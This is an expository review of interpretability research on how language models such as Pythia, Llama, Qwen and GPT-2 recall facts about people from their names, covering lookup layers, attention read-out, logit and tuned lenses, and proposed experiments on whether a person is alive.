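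The team then removed parts of the model to see which ones the lookup needed. Replacing the attention outputs of layer 0 or layer 1 with their averages destroyed the lookup, but doing the same from layer 2 onwards had a slight effect. Removing all the text before the name also made little difference, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the text has mentioned sport.

| What remains of the model at the name | Accuracy, layers up to 6 | Accuracy, layers up to 15 |
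|---|---|---|
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without the MLP of layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

The simplified model works in two stages. In layers 0 and 1, attention combines the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a representation from which a linear probe can read the sport. For two-token names, the first stage approximately adds one vector for the first name to another for the surname.

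The end of the second stage is somewhat arbitrary, because accuracy kept rising gradually when the team included more layers, and the MLPs of layers 8, 11 and 13 had large effects on the answer. The team thinks these later layers strengthen an existing signal. The selection of athletes also makes the model look slightly better than it is, since it includes some whose sport the model got right by chance.

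### The lookup resisted explanation

The MLPs can't find the sport by adding up evidence from the two halves of the name. If f is a score for basketball that depends on the first name and surname by simple addition, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If the model responded to "Michael" and "Jordan" separately, giving both real players a high score would mean giving at least one of the invented players a high score too. The model must therefore respond to the combination of the two names.

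The simplest way to do this would be to have neurons that are active only when both parts of the name are present, and that add all the facts about the person at once. Google DeepMind measured how far a neuron does this with the quantity

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

where a is the neuron's activation, averaged over many alternative names in practice. A neuron active only for Michael Jordan might have the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its excess is 1. A neuron that adds one unit for "Michael" and one for "Jordan" has the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its excess is 0.

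Many neurons that directly affected the sport had a positive excess. But a neuron's own activation function typically produced only about 23% of it. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had done part of the combining. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan also differed from those that mattered for another. Among nine facts, only two showed a moderate overlap, and both were years. It is therefore unlikely that a single set of neurons detects Jordan and supplies all the model's facts about him.

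The team's other hypothesis had two steps. The first MLPs would give each full name an arbitrary code, unlike the codes of similar names, and later MLPs would look up the sport for each code. If this were right, a probe should do no better than chance until the lookup begins and then improve suddenly. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs only partly broke up the additive structure of the names. The MLPs could still mix the two steps, but the team found this version extremely hard to test.

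One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It separated baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of 0.89, although on other text it also responded to unrelated words, such as "External" in the heading "External Links". Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. This means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%, which could easily leave the number of correct answers unchanged.

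### Which layers can the model skip?

The athlete study shows that a block of layers is enough, but it doesn't show whether each fact needs the whole block. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the layers that each fact requires in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used 2,000 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and another 2,000 for Qwen3 8B, all with one-token answers that the model got right.

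Their first operation, lock, freezes the name. They take the state at the name after layer ℓ and copy it to every higher layer at the same position. No later layer can then develop the name any further, but the rest of the prompt can still use it. The first sufficient layer is the lowest ℓ at which the model still answers correctly:

ℓ_attr = min { ℓ : the answer with the name locked after layer ℓ is correct }

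In the study's example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", locking the name's representation at too early a layer makes the model continue with something generic, such as "The". The model still answers "German" if the representation is locked at layer 9 or later.

Their second operation, isolate, tests which layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers feed Merkel's state directly from one chosen layer to the next chosen layer, and give the layers in between the states from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

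The search begins with Merkel's embeddings and always tries to skip as many layers as possible:

1. Feeding the embeddings straight into layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English".
2. Feeding them into layer 4 works, so the model can do without layers 0 to 3.
3. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8, so layers 5 to 7 are unnecessary too.

The search stops when the model can answer with the name locked at the latest output. Hochman and colleagues repeat the search without the upper limit at ℓ_attr to look for an alternative path, which allows longer jumps into deeper layers. Path lengths in the table count the embedding as the first step.

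| Average over 2,000 facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| First sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

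For most facts, then, the model builds the attribute at the name early, over several layers. A few facts were slower than average and needed layer 15 or even 20. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths use every layer up to their last one.

An early layer can be sufficient even if probe scores keep rising until the middle of the model. Later layers still process the other positions, and they may be able to use an attribute that a linear probe can't yet decode well.

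### Several routes to the same fact

About four in five facts had an alternative path, usually longer and much deeper than the main one. Hochman and colleagues also joined the first part of a main path to the last part of an alternative path. For about a third of the facts, at least one such hybrid worked. Different sets of layers can therefore do equivalent work, so it is misleading to assign a fact to one layer.

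The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. In a control, the researchers gave the skipped layers the latest state of Merkel's own name instead of states from the Gates prompt. The average length of the paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The main paths ended almost where they had before, although this is less informative because the search had a fixed upper limit.

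It is also unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths when processing normal text. They show what deeper layers can do when an experimenter sends them an early state. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities could be left over from training and play no role in an ordinary run.

### The last state is often not enough

If the attribute is complete at the end of the path, injecting that one state should be enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues tried several ways of injecting it, and the table shows how often the model failed to give the correct answer for main paths.

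| Intervention at the name | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state after the path with the Gates state | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Gates states in all earlier layers, final Merkel state in all later ones | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Final Merkel state in the path's layers and all later ones, Gates states in the skipped layers | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Final Merkel state in every layer | 37.0% | 62.7% |

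The first row shows that the model nearly always needs the state built by the path, and the second shows that this state alone is not enough in about half of the cases. Lock succeeds with the same final state because it leaves the earlier layers at the name untouched. Some information about Merkel must therefore reach later positions from those earlier layers, before the attribute is complete at the name.

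Another test supports this. The researchers gave a path layer the wrong input but restored its correct output at the name. The layer could still pass Merkel's state to the next layer of the path, but other positions could no longer get information about Merkel from it. In Llama, 50.1% of main paths and 80.6% of alternative paths needed at least one layer to send correct information to later positions. About 15% of all paths in the two models needed this at layer 0, long before the attribute should exist. At that depth, the model may be gathering parts of the name at the other positions and computing some of the answer there.

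The failure rates probably overstate how much information is missing. An early layer doesn't normally receive a state that several other layers have already processed, so it may handle that state badly. In the last row of the table, Llama still fails in 37% of cases. Conflicting information about Gates can't be the cause, because every layer there gets Merkel's final state and nothing about Gates.

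### Does redundancy explain the editing mismatch?

To explain the results of Hase and colleagues, Hochman and colleagues suggest that if several layers must process a name in turn, an edit can succeed by changing the step in any one of them, whether or not that layer holds most of the information. They didn't edit any facts to test this. In their first intervention, replacing the name's state after the path almost always spoiled the answer, so the model still depends on that state after computing the attribute. An edit in a later layer could therefore also succeed by overriding the attribute, without changing any step that produced it.

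Better ways of locating the layers may reduce the mismatch. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated the athlete probing in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes by training only the MLPs in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest. The old sport was less likely to return after these edits than after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, both when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the others. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than training the whole model.

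The two groups define success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the prompt used for editing, and an edit at almost any layer can do that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact could still be retrieved in other ways. Editing the layers that build the attribute did help on this stricter test. Guo and colleagues suspect that tracing often selects components that extract the fact or format the answer, so editing them can leave the fact itself in place.

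### Is there a layer where the name is complete?

A layer that is sufficient for one attribute is not necessarily the layer where the model finishes representing the person. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* looked for a layer where Phi-2, a 32-layer model, finishes this representation, and found none. The researchers compared the state at the last name token with the states and outputs of earlier layers, and no layer stood out as the main contributor. They also zeroed the output of one MLP or attention block at a time and measured how similar the resulting state was to the original. Apart from the first layer, no single block made a noticeable difference.

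However, these tests compare whole vectors, so they could show only gradual change even if one layer added an entire attribute. Suppose a name's state has length 10 and a layer adds "dead" as a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new states is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995, so they look almost identical.

The same study measured how much of the name itself the state contains. It trained a short prompt vector that made the model write out the full name from the state at the name's last token. This worked for 33% of names at the embedding and for 64% in the middle layers. For random sequences of three tokens, it never worked for more than 9%, so the model seems to treat names as units. A name's frequency in the training data affected success more than its number of tokens did.

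Hochman and colleagues ran a similar test on the states along their paths. They found a state that reproduced the full name on only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Their figures are lower, possibly because they used a fixed prompt instead of a trained one and because most main paths end before the middle layers. Still, the result suggests that a model can supply a fact about Merkel without first forming a state from which it could write "Angela Merkel".

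### What may carry over to gender and being alive

The first stage in the athlete study should apply to any attribute, because the model always has to combine the parts of a name. This stage may be almost enough for gender, because it brings information about the first name to the surname. Whether a person is alive is more like which sport an athlete plays, and would probably also need the MLP lookup that follows, which in Pythia 2.8B happens mainly in layers 2 to 6.

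The layer numbers are less likely to carry over. Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put the question before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the model could use the question while processing "Merkel". It can't do this in "Emma Goldman. Alive or dead? Answer:", where the question comes after the name. The researchers found no strong overall effect of word order, but they had few prompts with the name first. Their search could also miss paths with fewer layers because it always takes the longest jump available. For example, it might jump to layer 4 and then need layers 5, 6 and 7, when a shorter jump to layer 3 might have led straight to 7.

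A binary attribute raises a further problem for lock. A state with no useful information about Merkel will rarely produce "German" by luck, but it could easily produce "dead". If a model answers "dead" for every name it doesn't recognise, locking Goldman's bare embeddings already gives the right answer, "dead", and the result would be that no layer is needed. The test is more informative for Emma Watson, because the first sufficient layer would be the one where the answer changes from "dead" to "alive". Researchers should therefore record how far "dead" leads "alive" at each layer, for living and dead people of similar age.

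People with misleading first names would make the best test for gender. If the model answers "man" when we lock "George Eliot" at an early layer and "woman" when we lock it at a later one, then information about the novelist begins to outweigh the name "George" at the layer where the answer changes.

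## When does the model read the attribute out to answer?

A model can have an attribute ready at a person's name long before it answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the name's state was sufficient after about five of the 32 layers on average, but the answer appears only at the last position of the prompt, after the last layer. In between, attention has to carry the attribute from the name to that position, or carry information the model can use to work it out. Researchers have studied this step for facts such as sports, countries and employers. No experiment covers being alive, and the one study that mentions gender deliberately excluded it.

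### Three steps from the name to the answer

The standard account comes from Geva and colleagues, who used GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), with about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple", the steps are:

1. *Enrichment.* In the early and middle layers, the MLPs at the last name token add many facts about Beats Music to its state.
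2. *Arrival of the relation.* Attention at the last position collects what the prompt is asking for, here an owner.
3. *Extraction.* In the middle and upper layers, attention at the last position reads from the name and brings back "Apple".

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues multiplied the name's state by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these that appear on a list of roughly 1,100 tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J include "football", "NFL" and "retired".

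In both models, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's input embeddings had a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the name cut the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts "football" whether or not the model could use it to answer a question. The rate may also be too low in early layers, where the states are not yet in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes.

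### Cutting the connection to the name

To find out when information leaves the name, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout. An attention head gives each available position a score s, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Setting a position's attention score to minus infinity makes its attention weight zero. Suppose a head at the last position gives a score of 2 to "Goldman", 1 to "alive" and 0 to its own position. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the score for "Goldman" to minus infinity changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The researchers blocked attention this way in every head in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model.

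Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the attribute does. This order was the same whether the name came at the start of the prompt or later. The prediction usually survived when only the name's last token was left unblocked, but the probability typically fell by 50–100% when only an earlier name token was left.

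Blocking attention to the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 XL made no noticeable difference, so several layers probably carry it. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt also hurts the model's predictions, whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the name fell from 60% to 40%.

### What does attention bring back?

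Knockout shows that the model's answer depends on information from the name at these layers, but not what that information is. To find out, Geva and colleagues converted the attention output at the last position into token scores. They counted an extraction event when the top-scoring token matched the model's final answer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a match would rarely happen by chance.

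In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had an extraction event in at least one layer, compared with 76.7% in GPT-J, and prompts averaged about two such layers. Blocking the name did the most damage in these same layers. The MLPs at the last position met the same criterion for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

During extraction events, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own state, so attention doesn't simply copy whatever is most prominent there. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since giving the attention layers an early version of the name's state reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%.

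Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention heads. For 30% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the name directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, or 50–94% of depth. Some of the links seem to reflect what is typical for a name. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "oglu" to "Turkish", so it could produce a likely nationality even for someone absent from the training data. A head could link a first name to a gender in the same way.

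About a quarter to a third of prompts had no extraction event in attention. In those prompts, attention may bring back something the model still has to convert. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives an account like this, in which attention passes an "argument" to the last position and the MLPs there apply a "function" to it. For a question about Germany's capital, attention would bring "Germany", and an MLP would turn it into "Berlin". Similarly, attention might bring a person's year of death, and a late MLP might then produce "dead".

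### Several components add up to the answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that no single extraction step produces the answer. They studied 106 prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers. Their method, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much it adds directly to each token's score. They also split each attention head's contribution by the position it came from. Leaving out some rescaling, the part from position j is

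w_j · (x_j · W_V · W_O) · W_U

where x_j is the vector at that position, W_V and W_O are the head's weights and W_U is the unembedding matrix. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar split to isolate what each head carries from the last name token to the position just before the answer.

Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

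- *Subject heads* read mainly from the name and return facts about it.
- *Relation heads* read mainly from the question and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as all sports.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- *MLPs* also raise many answers of the right type, with no preference for the correct one.

These contributed 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the correct answer's score, after the researchers left out several components that lower it.

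An invented example for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows why adding them up works. It leaves out the mixed heads.

| Source | basketball | USA | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The subject heads favor "basketball" and "USA" equally, and the other components favor "basketball" and "tennis" equally. In the total, the logit for "basketball" is 2 higher than for either other word, which gives it a probability of 79% among the three.

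Different heads carry different attributes of the same person. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by applying individual subject heads to the state at the last name token and listing the tokens each head promoted. A blank cell means no relevant token had a probability above 1%.

| Head | Relation it serves | Michael Jordan | Stephen Hawking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 9 | Sport | basketball, shooting | |
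| Layer 22, head 17 | Sport | basketball, NBA | |
| Layer 17, head 2 | Country | USA, American, Chicago | England, British, London |
| Layer 17, head 17 | Country | Jordan, Nile | |
| Layer 18, head 14 | University | Chicago, Illinois | Cambridge, mathematic |

The fourth head apparently responds to the surname as the name of a country, not to the player. The second head is also narrower than "sport", because it promotes basketball but no other sport.

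This account differs from Geva and colleagues' three-step account on how the model selects the right fact. In theirs, the last position uses the relation to pick one attribute from the name. Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads return "basketball" even when the prompt is about Jordan's country. A few heads, including the first country head in the table, pay more attention to the name when the prompt is about a matching fact, but this was uncommon in their examples. On this account, much of the selection happens when the contributions are added together. The knockout results fit both accounts, since blocking the name would remove the requested fact along with the others.

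The relative importance of the four mechanisms varies by relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss by 17% for sports and by 250% for the country a landmark is in. For sports, removing the mixed heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 346%, and removing the MLPs' raised it by 483%.

Attributes can also reach the last position indirectly, through the words of the question. In Pythia 6.9B, one head in layer 26 returned the right sport while reading only from those words. When the researchers blocked the words from attending to the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport, so the attribute had evidently moved from the name to the question first. Blocking only the link between the name and the last position would not reveal this path.

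Chughtai and colleagues avoided gender because they expected the model to get "male" from the token "Michael" without enrichment, but they did not test this.

The additive account affects how researchers should measure when the model reads out whether a person is alive. Earlier examples used the lead of "dead" over "alive". If the relation heads add 2 to the scores of both words, this lead doesn't change, so it can't show when information about the question reaches the last position. Comparing the scores of both words with those of unrelated words would show this.

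### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Another way to time the read-out is to follow the prediction at the last position from layer to layer. The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding to an intermediate state:

logit lens = LayerNorm( x(ℓ) ) · W_U

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer if later layers added nothing. The attributes rate and extraction events use the same kind of projection, so they share its weaknesses.

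The main weakness is that middle layers may represent the answer in a different format. Suppose that the unembedding matrix reads "dead" from the second coordinate of a state, but layer 20 represents it in the first, as (3, 0). The logit lens gives "dead" a score of 0, although the next layer only has to swap the coordinates. The tuned lens allows for this by learning a correction for each layer:

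tuned lens = LayerNorm( W_ℓ · x(ℓ) + b_ℓ ) · W_U

Researchers train W_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. States may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, according to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens favoured some tokens over others in GPT-Neo 2.7B until the very end of the network, and that it worked poorly on BLOOM and a small OPT model.

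The tuned lens has the opposite risk, because like a probe, it might decode the answer before the model can use it. The 2023 paper's causal experiments suggest that the lens relies on features similar to those the model uses, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it for every layer and fact.

### Storing more facts delays the answer

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used these lenses in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* to test what determines the timing. A looped transformer passes its states through the same block of layers several times. They ran a block of 11 layers four or eight times. They trained the models on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, employer and major. They chose these values at random, so the models couldn't infer them from a person's name.

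The measurements come from the positions where the model predicts the attribute, not from the name. The score is the number of readable bits:

M = H₀ − CE

H₀ is the source entropy, log₂ K, which is the number of bits needed to specify one of K equally likely values. For 200 birth cities, H₀ is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the lens assigns to the correct value.

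| Probability of the correct city | −log₂ p | Readable bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | −2.32 |
| 1 in 200 (a uniform guess) | 7.64 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 6.64 |
| Certain | 0 | 7.64 |

Half of the maximum score is 3.82 bits, which corresponds to a probability of only about 7%. A model at that level has narrowed down the options but would often still give the wrong city.

All the main looped models ended with nearly the same score, but the score rose at a greater depth in models that had stored more people. The table shows the depth at which the score, averaged over the five attributes, reached half its final value. For looped models, depth counts every pass through the block.

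| People stored | Ordinary single-pass model | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 65% | 25% or less | 23% |
| 50,000 | 83% | 40% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 65% | 61% |

With 100,000 people, the ordinary model reached the halfway point only between its last two layers. Adding layers alone did not make the facts appear earlier. Ordinary models of the same width with 44 or 88 separate layers reached the halfway point at 81–88% of depth.

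Recall also took more loops when more were available. To reach 95% of its final score, the eight-loop model needed 1.8 to 1.9 times as many loops as the four-loop model trained on the same number of people. Recall was spread over most of the available loops rather than requiring a fixed amount of processing.

Training usually scores only the prediction after the last loop, so the model isn't rewarded for having the answer sooner. Massoli and colleagues therefore trained eight further models with a score after every loop and a separate rescaling step for each loop's prediction. In all eight, the facts were readable after the first loop, at 8.89–8.90 bits and within 0.02 bits of the final value. The matching models with normal training took 2.0 to 6.8 loops to reach 95% of their final score. The researchers changed the scoring and the rescaling together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.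 Each comparison also used only one training run per version.

When a model reads out a fact therefore depends on the fact itself, how many facts the model stores, how deep it is and what its training rewards. If a model's answer about being alive forms later than its answer about gender, that alone doesn't show that being alive is harder to recall. The percentages come from tiny models trained on random facts, so they should not be applied to a model such as Llama. In natural text, names give clues about people's attributes, and some people appear far more often than others.

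The choice of lens also made a large difference. After the first loop, the normally trained models in the eight comparisons scored between −94 and −1 bits with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step, and between −0.6 and 5.3 bits with a tuned lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the facts appear later than they do.

To check that the lens was not supplying the facts itself, Massoli and colleagues fitted it on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35% that the model had also learned. The final scores for the two groups were almost the same. For the remaining 5%, who were not in any training data, the lens always did worse than a uniform guess. The states of these unknown people still differed from one another as clearly as those of known people, so distinct states are not evidence that a model has stored anything about the people. Only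 the states of known people came to group by the correct attribute value.

A second experiment tested whether a looped model uses intermediate facts. The model had learned to follow chains of relations from one entity to the next. In ten-step chains, the researchers replaced the part of the model's state that encoded an intermediate entity. When they did this in loops 2 to 5, the final answer changed to match the new entity in 79–97% of cases. Replacing random directions of the same size was far less effective. A language model could similarly use a year of death as an intermediate step towards "dead", although nobody has tested this.

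### Copying from the prompt is also late

A model doesn't need a stored fact if the prompt already contains the answer. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, using prompts that give a name such as "Einstein" and then ask for it.

One experiment tested which layers are sufficient by letting the last position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers. In the second half, eight-layer windows worked best around layer 20, much worse around layer 24, and somewhat better again near the end. The best 12-layer windows succeeded almost every time. The layers around layer 20 and near the end were also necessary, since blocking the name there caused the most failures.

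For this second test, they set the attention weight on the name to zero after all the weights were computed. In the example with "Goldman", the other two weights would stay at 0.24 and 0.09 instead of rising to 0.73 and 0.27, as they do under attention knockout. Any damage must then come from losing the name, not from extra attention to other words.

Similar evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to generate other prompts that make one attention head in layer 9 produce almost the same output. The generated prompts shared the name to be copied but varied in other details.

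Stored facts and copied names thus both reach the last position late, but early MLPs must first add a stored fact at the name, while a name to be copied is already in the prompt. Late attention to Goldman's name is therefore not enough to show that the model recalled her death. If the prompt says that she died in 1940, the model can take the answer from there. Researchers could distinguish recall from copying by blocking the last position's attention first to the name and then to the sentence about her death.

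Other words in the prompt affect the answer even when they don't contain it. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name, the model gave a different form of the name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt types, it often gave a wrong name or none at all, because the last position attended less to the right name. Letting the other words attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6 improved the results considerably. Early layers can therefore prepare a read-out that happens much later.

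### Recall heads change during training

The components that read out the attribute also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. They used 160 facts, mainly about places, companies, books and films. For each token, they traced the prediction backwards through the network and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They then sorted the model's 1,024 attention heads by the range of tokens for which each head was active.

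| Role of the head | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General: active across the whole sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Active for the answers of a whole relation, such as capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Active only for the answers to particular facts | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The totals include a few heads that were active mainly on names and answers. General heads were the most stable, with a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Heads for particular facts had only a 48% chance, and 29% of them became inactive. Even the last snapshot shared few of these heads with the finished model, with an overlap of 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. But that comparison spans a long stretch of training, from 838 billion to 2.7 trillion tokens.

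The MLPs looked much more stable, but this may partly reflect the method. Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP, which contains thousands of neurons, as one unit, and a unit that large will nearly always seem general. They also used a higher threshold for MLPs than for heads.

The model also learned some relations sooner than others. It first reached 80% accuracy after 104 billion tokens on facts about places and similar categories, but only after 293 billion on facts whose answer was a person's name. The researchers suggest this is because there are more prominent people than places to choose from. By that reasoning, the model should easily learn "alive" and "dead" as possible answers, but it still has to learn which one applies to each person.

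The number of a head that carries information about a person's gender or whether they are alive may be valid only for the version of the model in which it was found. The broader pattern, with general heads first and specialised ones later, is more likely to carry over, though the evidence for it comes from one model.

### A prediction for "Is this person still alive?"

A good model continues the prompt "Emma Goldman. Is this person still alive? Answer:" with "No". No experiment has traced how a model processes this question, so the following account is a prediction from the studies above.

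1. In roughly the first third of the layers, attention brings "Emma" to "Goldman", and MLPs there add facts about her. These may include "dead" or the year 1940.
2. In the middle layers, attention at "person" and "alive" may fetch some of these facts, because "this person" refers to Goldman.
3. The last position collects the question. Relation heads and MLPs raise the scores of "Yes" and "No" by similar amounts.
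4. In the second half of the model, attention at the last position brings information about her death, either from "Goldman" or from the words of the question.
5. Late MLPs turn this information into "No".

The last step is needed because "No" is not an attribute of Goldman. If the question were "Is this person dead?", the same fact would have to produce "Yes". Extraction events would probably miss the read-out because the top token from attention would be something like "dead" or "1940" instead of "No".

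| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Block attention from the last position to "Goldman" in the second half of the model | The lead of "No" shrinks but may not disappear |
| Also block the question's words from attending to "Goldman" | The lead shrinks much further |
| Replace "still alive" with "dead" in the question | The state at "Goldman" is identical, and the answer changes to "Yes" |
| Replace the state at "Goldman" with its version from the first few layers | The model can no longer tell Goldman from a living person of similar background |

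For the blocking tests, the prompt should begin with a neutral word such as "Fact:". Otherwise "Emma" is the first token, and blocking it could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to Goldman.

The last test in the table should give a different result if the question is "Is this person a woman?" "Emma" is enough to answer that question, so an early version of the state at "Goldman" should still lead to "Yes".
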